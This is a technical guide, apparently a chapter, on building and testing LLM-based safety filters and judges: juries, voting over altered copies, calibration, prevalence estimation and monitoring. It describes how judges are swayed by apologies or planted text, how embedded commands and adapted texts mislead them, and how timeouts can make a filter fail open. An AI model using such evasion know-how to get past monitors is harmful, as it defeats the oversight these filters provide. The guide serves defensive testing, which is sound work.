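Some rewrites work because a classifier relies on wording that usually accompanies safe text. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 models, most of them from 2024, which of two chatbot replies was safer. In one test, the replies were identical except for a feature added to one of them, such as an apology, so the right answer was always a tie. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a model preferred the reply with the apology to the one without it.

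| Judge | Net preference for the apology |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 83 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 |
| Command R Plus | −2 |
| Command R | −49 |

The apology did not change the harmful content that followed it. An invented source had the opposite effect on about half of the judges, which rated the reply as less safe. The effects were smaller when the two replies came from different chatbots. Adding an apology to one chatbot's replies changed its share of wins by up to 15 points, and swapping the order of the replies changed it by up to 29.

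Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then formed juries that decided by majority. The best consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen partly because their preferences for the first or second reply offset one another. It was less biased than most single judges but still favoured apologies, probably because two of its three members strongly preferred them, as the table shows, and could outvote the third. In a jury of three, opposing biases help only if no two members lean the same way on the feature the text's author uses.

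The judges compared replies instead of flagging texts, and the researchers did not search for the most effective features to add, though a deliberate search can find stronger ones. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, cites work by Raina and colleagues in which short phrases found using small models also inflated the scores given by large ones. It also cites a test in which changing only the judge's prompt template altered its resistance to attack by up to 40 percentage points. An operator should therefore compare several prompts on misleading texts before adding more voters.

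### Panels against misleading text

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of panels with single judges. Models judged answers, search results and code that contained text intended to change the verdict. An attack succeeded if it moved a score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. The table gives success rates for a plain embedded command and for text that a search program adapted using a model's responses.

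| Judge | Plain command | Adapted text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 42.9% |
| Five models of mixed design | 18.7% | 26.8% |
| Seven models of mixed design | 12.4% | 19.3% |

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a later thesis (Maloyan, 2026), presents this as a fall from 73.8% to 19.3%, but that compares the weakest judge with the largest panel. Compared with Claude 3 Opus, the most resistant single judge, the fall is from 42.9% to 19.3%, which would still be a large improvement.

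However, the panel figures are hard to reconcile with those for single judges. The paper names only five models, and the adapted text misled them at rates from 42.9% to 73.8%. If those five formed the panel and their errors were independent, the text would mislead a majority 66% of the time. The lowest rate possible with those five, under any pattern of errors, is about 31%, which is still above the reported 27%. The panels may have included other models, or the use of median scores may have changed what counted as a success.

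Maloyan and Namiot also report that 50% to 63% of the attacks that worked on one open model worked on another, and conclude that the models share weaknesses. But for the three kinds of attack that did not use a search, these rates are almost the same as the open models' ordinary failure rates, so success against one model did little to predict success against another. The adapted text succeeded 58% of the time on other open models, compared with 68% on the model the search targeted. Mixing model families may therefore help against an attacker who can test only one of them. The paper doesn't describe a search against a whole panel or report how many false alarms the panels raised.

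CourtGuard, the courtroom-style method of Wu and Maslowski, generally flagged less of everything in the tests described earlier. A further collection of harmless prompts and attempts to break a model's safety rules confirms the pattern:

| Model | False alarms, direct | False alarms, court |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12b | 58.1% | 51.5% |
| Llama-3.3-8B | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 5.4% | 3.2% |

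Detection fell for all three models on the same collection. The paper gives two conflicting sets of detection rates, but Llama's fell from about 60% to 34% in both. Wu and Maslowski think the direct judge often assumes a label before it analyzes the text, while the court has to consider an innocent explanation. This requirement could help a hostile author, who can write the innocent explanation into the text for the defender to repeat. Wu and Maslowski tested only fixed attacks, so the size of this risk is unknown.

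### Voting over altered copies

Voters can also read different versions of the text. *SmoothLLM* (2023) adapted this idea from image classifiers to chatbots. The program makes several copies of a user's prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and sends the copies to the chatbot. If most replies comply with a harmful request, the program returns one of them. Otherwise, it returns a refusal. The method works best against attacks that depend on an exact string of characters, because small changes disrupt the attack but leave ordinary sentences readable.

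Erase-and-Check, another early defence, checks shortened versions of a prompt, each with some of the text removed. If an author has disguised a harmful request by adding text to it, one of these versions may contain the request alone. But each extra version, like each extra segment of a web page, adds another chance of a false alarm. With 21 versions and a 2% false-alarm rate on each, between 2% and 35% of harmless texts would get at least one flag, depending on how strongly the errors correlate.

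*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods with its own, which changes each copy and then restores readable wording, for example by paraphrasing. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B and how often the model followed instructions in harmless prompts.

| Defence | Machine-made strings | Fluent persuasion | Combined strategies | Harmless instructions followed |
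|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | 61.6% |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 31.3% |
| Erase-and-Check | 10.3% | 6% | 34% | 34.4% |
| Disrupt and rectify | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 58.0% |

SmoothLLM's weakness against fluent text is clearer on Vicuna, an older model. There, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of machine-made strings from 95.2% to 8.6%, but it cut the success rate of fluent persuasion only from 98% to 52%. When the persuasion program could adapt to the defence, its success rate rose to 60%. The rise is modest, but Lin and colleagues adapted only this one existing program, which is a weaker test than the searches by Nasr and colleagues.

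The loss on harmless prompts may overstate the loss for a mail filter, because SmoothLLM answers an altered prompt, whereas a filter needs only a label from the altered copies and can deliver the original e-mail. But random changes can make harmless text look suspicious. These experiments didn't measure false alarms on mail, so an operator would have to measure them.

The guarantee in the paper's title depends on α, the chance that the model refuses one altered copy of a given attack. For a vote over N copies to refuse the attack with probability at least 1 − ε, it is sufficient that

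α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

With ten copies and ε = 5%, the formula requires α to be at least 0.89, but an exact binomial calculation shows that about 0.70 is enough. The vote will still usually be wrong if an author finds a text that misleads the classifier in most of its altered copies. If α is 0.3, for example, adding copies makes the wrong decision more likely.

More copies also added little in the favourable case. On Llama 2, Lin and colleagues' method cut the success rate of machine-made strings from 49.4% to between 0.5% and 1.0% with two copies, and to between 0% and 0.8% with ten. Ten copies took 7.7 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for two. An operator trying this approach can start with two or three copies, using paraphrases as well as character changes. The paraphrasing model will also read the hostile text, so it should have no access to tools.

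### Testing with adapted texts

The test has to target the whole deployed rule, including the number of votes, the flagging threshold, stored verdicts, retries and the treatment of missing verdicts. An author who can't get a "pass" may try to cause a timeout instead, which works if the filter lets text through when a verdict is missing. Testers should know how the filter works and see at least as much feedback as a real author could. They also need to check that each text that passes is still harmful, since a rewrite can get past the filter by removing the harmful instruction.

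Automated searches are useful but don't replace people. The search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them. To measure what voting adds, testers can attack a single call and the full vote with the same number of attempts. They should then resend each successful text about 20 times with stored verdicts switched off, to separate texts that pass reliably from those that passed once by luck.

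Results for adapted attacks belong in a separate table from results for ordinary traffic. If a filter catches 950 of 1,000 ordinary attacks and none of 50 adapted ones, the combined detection rate is 90.5%, which hides the failure on the adapted texts. A more informative figure is the share of testers' attacks that succeed within 10 and within 100 attempts. After any change to the model, prompt or voting rule, testers need to search for adapted attacks again, because texts adapted to the old filter show little about the new one.

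A test in which no attack succeeds also has to be large. As in the test of output limits, 300 independent attempts without a success are still consistent with a success rate of up to 1%. At that rate, an equally skilled author would have a good chance of succeeding within 100 attempts.

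## Calibrating the scores and testing the whole system

Reviewers need a score as well as a flag to decide which of a hundred suspicious e-mails to open first. The operator can use that score to weigh misses against false alarms only if it works as a probability. The operator also needs to measure how well the whole filter performs, including failed calls, and to notice if it gets worse. All of this requires labelled texts, and percentages from a small set of them are less certain than they look.

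### Three sources of a score

Reading the probability of the label token takes only one call and gives a value anywhere from 0 to 1. In *Auditing the Judge*, which studies models that check solutions to mathematics problems, Gulati and Wunder (2026) describe a sampled verdict as a one-bit reduction of this probability. A sampled "flag" looks the same whether its probability was 0.55 or 0.99. But many providers don't return token probabilities. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) left calibration out of a comparison of 21 judge models because most of the providers withheld them.

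When a model reasons before giving its verdict, the label token mostly repeats a decision already made. In *Cherry-pick Override*, the study of fact-checking with conflicting evidence, gpt-oss-120b wrote its reasoning and then a verdict. Over 279 responses, the verdict's median probability was 1.000 and its lowest was 0.99998. In 57 of them, the model wrongly picked a side, and the label for conflicting evidence was never among the 20 most likely tokens. An earlier attempt to get a score from a single-letter answer also failed, because the most likely alternatives were punctuation marks and word fragments instead of other verdicts.

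The vote share, the fraction of valid votes for "flag", works with any provider and any model, but it is coarse. Five votes can give only six scores (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), so the operator can't set a cut-off at 0.9 or rank the texts that got five flags. Some papers use a different score. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) divides the number of votes for the most common answer by the total. With two labels and five votes, this score has only three possible values (0.6, 0.8 and 1), and a 1 can mean five flags or five passes.

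A unanimous vote doesn't make the verdict certain either. A text that the model flags on 55% of calls gets five flags out of five about 5% of the time. In the invented counts used earlier to choose a threshold, only 44% of the texts with five flags were harmful.

Extra votes don't make the score any finer if the model gives the same verdict almost every time. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, made a guard model repeat its reasoning and found that only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed, so nearly all of that guard's vote shares would be 0 or 1.

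The third source is the confidence that the model states in its answer. Using it requires no access to token probabilities, but models tend to repeat a few values, such as 95%. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) describes a remedy that does require token probabilities, because it averages the possible scores weighted by the probabilities of their digits. Suppose a model writes 95, but the first digit had a 0.7 chance of being 9 and a 0.3 chance of being 8. If the second digit is 5 either way, the weighted average is 92.

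*CLSGen* (2026) notes that stated confidence is often too high, while token probabilities depend on how the software splits a label into tokens. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) requires that the two scores refer to the same answer when they are compared. An operator breaks this rule by taking the verdict from one call and the stated confidence from another.

Some uses of a score don't require calibration. If reviewers have time for a fixed number of texts, only the order of the scores matters. Gulati and Wunder show how much such a review achieves. If a share e of all verdicts is wrong, and reviewing a share b of the texts finds a share R of the errors, then

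error rate among the rest = e(1 − R) / (1 − b).

If 5% of verdicts are wrong and reviewing the least certain 10% finds 40% of the errors, the error rate among the rest is 3.3%. Operators should compare scores at the share of verdicts they can review. In one of Gulati and Wunder's tests, two scores were hard to tell apart by AUROC, a summary of ranking quality over all possible shares. At a review share of 5%, however, reviewing by one score found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors than reviewing by the other.

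### Measuring calibration

An operator who compares a score with a cost-based cut-off, such as the 2% or 9% in the earlier examples, does need a calibrated score. To check calibration, the operator sorts labelled texts into bins by score. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the scores in a bin and the share of its texts that are harmful, with larger bins counting for more:

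ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |harmful share in bin b − mean score in bin b|, summed over all bins b.

Here n_b is the number of texts in bin b and N is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between a text's score s and its label y, which is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one:

Brier score = Σ (s − y)² / N, summed over all texts.

Lower is better for both. An invented classifier gives three different scores to 100 texts:

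| Score | Texts | Harmful | Gap | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 32 (80%) | 0.15 | 7.3 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 10 (50%) | 0.10 | 5.2 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 4 (10%) | 0.05 | 3.7 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.10, and the Brier score is 16.2/100 = 0.162. Replacing the scores with the observed shares of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.10 would cut the ECE to zero but the Brier score only to 0.150. The remaining 0.150 comes from harmful and harmless texts that share a score, which no recalibration can separate.

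A low ECE therefore doesn't make a score useful. If the classifier scored every text 0.46, its ECE would be zero, because 46 of the 100 texts are harmful, but the score could not distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones. The Brier score would rise to 0.248. Studies of guard models usually compute ECE from the model's confidence in whichever label it chose, so a text with a 0.95 probability of harm and one with a 0.05 probability go into the same bin.

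### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling corrects scores that are too extreme. It divides a score's log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), by a number T and converts the result back into a probability. The formula resembles the one for sampling temperature, but the operator applies it to finished scores, so the model's output stays the same. Operators usually choose the T that makes the labels in a labelled set most probable. In the example, that value is about 1.7, which turns the scores into 0.85, 0.56 and 0.15 and cuts the ECE from 0.10 to about 0.05.

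Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the texts or move any score across 0.5, so it can't correct a classifier that flags too much at that cut-off. An operator with a different cut-off has to convert it as well, since a score that was 0.95 is now 0.85. The method also can't adjust a vote share of 0 or 1, because its log-odds are infinite.

Isotonic regression replaces scores with observed frequencies, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Suppose a classifier gives three different scores to 20 texts each, and the harmful shares, from the lowest score to the highest, are 50%, 40% and 75%. The first two are out of order, so the method pools them and assigns 45% to both. Isotonic regression works on vote shares and can correct more kinds of error than temperature scaling, but it easily fits noise when there are few labelled texts. Whichever method the operator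 uses, they should measure the ECE after correction on texts not used for the fitting.

### What studies of guard models found

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 collections of prompts and chatbot responses. The models' average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% on prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% on responses. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their labels a confidence above 90%.

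The researchers then tried several corrections. They fitted temperature scaling on one collection, XSTest, and applied it to all the others. Contextual calibration needs no labels. It runs the guard on a blank text and divides out the preference that the guard shows for either label. The table gives some of the average ECEs:

| Guard and task | Before | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
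|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% |
| MD-Judge, responses | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

Temperature scaling usually helped a little, but it made MD-Judge, the best-calibrated guard on responses, worse. Contextual calibration nearly tripled that guard's error.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) reports much larger gains from temperature scaling. Six general open models, all released by the end of 2024, labelled about 200 texts from each of seven safety collections, half of them harmful. All were overconfident, with ECEs from 0.126 to 0.368, and fitting one T per model reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu fitted T on half of the pooled texts and tested it on the other half, whereas Liu and colleagues tested theirs on different kinds of text from those they had fitted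 it on. That probably explains much of the difference, and is a good reason to fit T on the operator's own traffic.

Hu's results also show that an average ECE can hide important errors. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful texts but 0.730 on harmless ones, and it flagged 85% of the harmless texts. Temperature scaling removes none of these false alarms. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking but missed 54% of harmful texts.

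Two other findings qualify the earlier comparison of scores. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than the label probability, even though Hu's prompt allowed only whole numbers from 1 to 10. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, had an ECE of 0.109 when Hu read its label probability after the reasoning. It mislabelled about 18.5% of the texts, so its ECE would have been about 0.185 if its probabilities had all been close to 1, as those of gpt-oss-120b were. An operator can check whether a model's probabilities are all close to 1 by looking at its scores for a few hundred texts.

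In its own comparison, *Safety Reconstructed* reports an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0875 for its guard. It also counts overconfident errors, which are wrong labels with a confidence above 90%. This count is worth copying because a reviewer who reads only the texts labeled with the least confidence will never see those errors.

### When prevalence changes

Calibration holds only for the mix of texts used to establish it. If prevalence changes from π to π′ and nothing else does, the odds that a text with a given score is harmful are multiplied by

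[π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

Suppose that half of the labelled texts are harmful, as in Hu's collections, and that 90% of the texts with a score of 0.9 are harmful. The odds that such a text is harmful are then 9 to 1. In a stream where 1% of texts are harmful, those odds are multiplied by 1/99, which reduces them to about 0.09 and the probability to 8.3%. A text would need a score of 0.99 to have an even chance of being harmful.

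Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because it moves scores towards or away from 0.5, while a change in prevalence shifts all the log-odds in the same direction by the same amount. Vote shares need correcting too. In the invented test of 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless texts, 89% of the texts with five flags were harmful. That figure was 44% in the stream with a prevalence of 1%, and would be 7% at 0.1%.

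The formula assumes that both the harmful and the harmless texts are of the same kinds as before. A new family of attacks can have quite different scores, and the operator then needs new labels.

### Testing the complete system

Detection and false-alarm rates should be measured on the complete filter, including its parser, deadline, retries and defaults. The test should also run under a realistic load, because many votes may miss the deadline on a busy server even if none do on a quiet one.

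A separate check of the output format can miss failures that only harmful text triggers, if the check uses harmless text. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tried 37 general models, most of them from 2024, as judges of chatbots' answers. They first tested whether the models produced readable records, using 15 answers chosen because they contained nothing offensive, and dropped seven models. When the remaining models judged harmful material, they also had to drop o1, o1-mini and o3-mini because content filters blocked the inputs.

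The number of harmful texts in the test limits how precisely it can measure the detection rate. With 200 harmful texts and a detection rate of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±4 points. Narrowing it to ±2 points requires about 860 harmful texts.

A classifier that raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless texts may still have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, since at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none (0.999^3000 = 0.05). In general, a test with no false alarms on n harmless texts bounds the rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. Even a rate of 0.1% can be too high when attacks are rare. If only 0.1% of texts are attacks, about half of the flags would be false. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns of this problem in content moderation.

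### More texts or more calls

Five calls on one text are not equivalent to one call on each of five texts, because the model tends to repeat its errors. If the operator makes m calls on each of N harmful texts, the variance of the measured single-call detection rate D is

D(1 − D) · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] / N,

where ρ is the error correlation. More calls shrink only the second term in the brackets. With D at 90% and the correlation of 0.71 from the invented five-vote counts, the margins are:

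| Harmful texts | Calls per text | Total calls | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±4.2 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | ±3.6 points |
| 200 | unlimited | unlimited | ±3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±1.9 points |

Repeating calls on the same text makes sense when texts are expensive to find and label. If a labelled text costs as much as c calls, about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ) calls per text give the most precise estimate for a given budget. With c = 20 and ρ = 0.71, that is about three calls. If the labels already exist, one call per text is best for measuring the rate, but the operator needs a second call to estimate ρ or apply the two-call method. For a filter that votes, one complete vote replaces each single call.

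Texts can also be near-copies of each other. Two hundred e-mails from four phishing campaigns are weak evidence about a fifth. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem in comments on scientific papers. Its procedure draws whole papers at random, with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this 10,000 times. The spread of the results reflects differences between papers. An operator can do the same with whole campaigns or senders, if there are more than a few.

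### Agreement and correctness

A high rate of agreement with human labels is easy to reach when attacks are rare. A program that passes everything agrees with the true labels on 99% of the stream. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. For the program that passes everything, both are 0.99, so kappa is zero. For a classifier with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, p_o is 0.979, p_e is 0.962 and kappa is 0.46. If half the texts were harmful, the same classifier would have a kappa of 0.88. An operator should not compare kappas from test sets with different prevalence, and should report both error rates alongside kappa.

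Kappa is useful for checking the labels. In *Cherry-pick Override*, two people read the same 20 claims and decided whether each should count as conflicting. They agreed on 15, rejecting all of them. Of the other five, one person accepted three and the other accepted the remaining two, which gives a kappa of −0.14. Labels this inconsistent can't be used to measure any classifier precisely.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to several votes per text. Observed agreement is the share of vote pairs on the same text that match, and chance agreement is the sum of the squared label frequencies. In the invented five-vote counts for harmful texts, 94.8% of pairs match. Since 90% of all votes are "flag", chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa is (0.948 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.71.

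The kappa of 0.71 equals the error correlation because all of these texts are harmful, so each "pass" is an error. A high kappa here means that the votes are wrong on the same texts, which is why voting helps so little. It is not a sign of reliability.

Norman and colleagues found the same problem in real judges. They gave the 21 models pairs of answers and measured how well each model's repeated verdicts matched and how much its verdicts favoured one position. Of the 16 models that had both measurements, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability, at 0.992 out of 1, but also the strongest position bias, choosing the answer in one position about 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, a set of pairs with an objectively better answer, it was right on 64.5% of pairs and had a kappa of 0.29.

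Norman and colleagues' most striking figures need more caution. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human judges on 84.9% of comparisons but had a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute the difference to chance agreement, but with the chance level of one third that they assume, 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77. The percentage leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, and the kappa probably includes them, which would explain much of the gap between 0.77 and 0.51.

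### Estimating how much harmful text arrives

The share of texts that a filter flags is not the prevalence, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. If q is the flagged share, then

q = πD + (1 − π)F, and therefore π = (q − F) / (D − F).

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which came from epidemiology in 1978, estimates the share of texts that should be flagged from the share that were flagged and the classifier's error rates. If 2.88% of texts were flagged, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the estimate is (0.0288 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) = 1%. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies the correction to untrusted add-ons for software agents. A classifier marked 26.1% of them as vulnerable, and the correction raised this only to 26.5% because the misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

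The error rates are also estimates, and their uncertainty carries over to the prevalence estimate. Suppose the 2% false-alarm rate comes from 60 false alarms in 3,000 harmless texts, and the 90% detection rate comes from 200 harmful texts. The 95% interval for the prevalence then runs from about 0.4% to 1.6%, even with 100,000 texts in the stream. Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, so labeling more harmless texts would improve the estimate most. With only 300 harmless texts, the interval would include zero.

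Several recent papers work out such intervals for language-model judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for the interval and a way to allocate the labelled texts that shortens it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimate's large-sample distribution, assuming the labelled texts are independent of the texts under study. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can widen sharply when D − F is small, since the formula divides by that difference.

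That last paper also considers an alternative called PPI++. The operator labels a random sample of live texts and calculates

prevalence = harmful share of the sample + λ · (flagged share of the stream − flagged share of the sample).

λ controls how much weight the classifier gets, and the method sets it to reduce the variance. The operator doesn't have to assume that error rates from an older test set still apply. But at a prevalence of 1%, a sample of 1,000 texts contains only about ten attacks, so this approach needs a lot of labelling.

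Simple interval formulas can fail when a test shows no errors of one kind, because they then treat that error rate as exactly zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this by drawing 200,000 sets of plausible error rates, which allow for errors the test happened to miss. In its experiment, the correction reduced an apparent difference between two conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, so the true difference could lie in either direction.

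No correction can recover attacks that a filter never flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction-handling agents that flagged nothing in one test, so the formula had nothing to correct. When a judge catches only about a fifth of faults and flags 10% of cases, the true share of faulty cases could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's exact error rates. The correction also assumes that D and F are the same in the stream as in the test. If attackers have adapted their texts to the filter, D is lower in the stream and the formula underestimates the prevalence.

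### Monitoring a live filter

The operator should keep a fixed set of labelled texts and run it through the complete filter after every change of model, prompt, parser or provider. A change of provider can alter verdicts even when the model's name stays the same. In *Cherry-pick Override*, two hosting routes for gpt-oss-120b, with the same prompt and greedy decoding, gave different verdicts on 62 of 279 claims (22%). The study didn't repeat calls on either route, so some of those differences may be variation that would also appear between identical calls. Running the set twice on the old configuration before a change shows how much of this variation to expect. The operator should also run the set regularly when nothing appears to have changed, because providers sometimes update hosted models without notice, as Norman and colleagues point out.

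Comparing the results text by text reveals more than comparing two percentages. Suppose that after an update, the filter misses 30 harmful texts that it used to catch and catches 12 that it used to miss. The net loss is 18, with a standard error of √(30 + 12), or about 6.5, so the filter has very probably become worse. On a set of 1,000 texts, the catch rate might fall from 90% to 88.2%, a change that an operator could easily dismiss by looking only at the margins of error of the two rates. Any change of model also requires recalibration, since the old T or table of vote counts was fitted to the old model.

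Two further signals need no labels. The rate of invalid votes, broken down by cause, sender and text length, can show an overloaded service, a broken parser or a new kind of text that the model refuses. The rate of split votes shows whether the model has become more or less certain. In the invented five-vote counts, about 2,290 of 100,000 texts a day would have split votes, with chance variation of about 48 either way, so a day with 2,600 would be worth investigating. A sudden fall is also worth investigating, because a cache may have started returning stored answers. But an attack that gets five pass votes changes neither rate.

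To find those attacks, someone has to read texts that the filter passed. If the filter blocks a text only after three flags, 1,421 of the passed texts in the invented stream have one or two flags, and 35 of them are harmful. Another 95,828 have no flags, and 55 of them are harmful. Auditors could read all of the first group and a random 3,000 of the second. Each attack found in the random sample would represent about 32 among the texts with no flags. If the auditors found two, they would estimate 35 + 64 = 99 misses, close to the true 90.

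One day's sample is too small, since it has an 18% chance of containing no attacks from the second group. Ten days of samples would contain about 17, enough to estimate that group's misses to within about 50% of their true number. The attacks that auditors find are useful for later tests, but the operator should keep them separate from the fixed set. The filter missed all of them, so adding them would lower the measured detection rate even if the filter had not changed.
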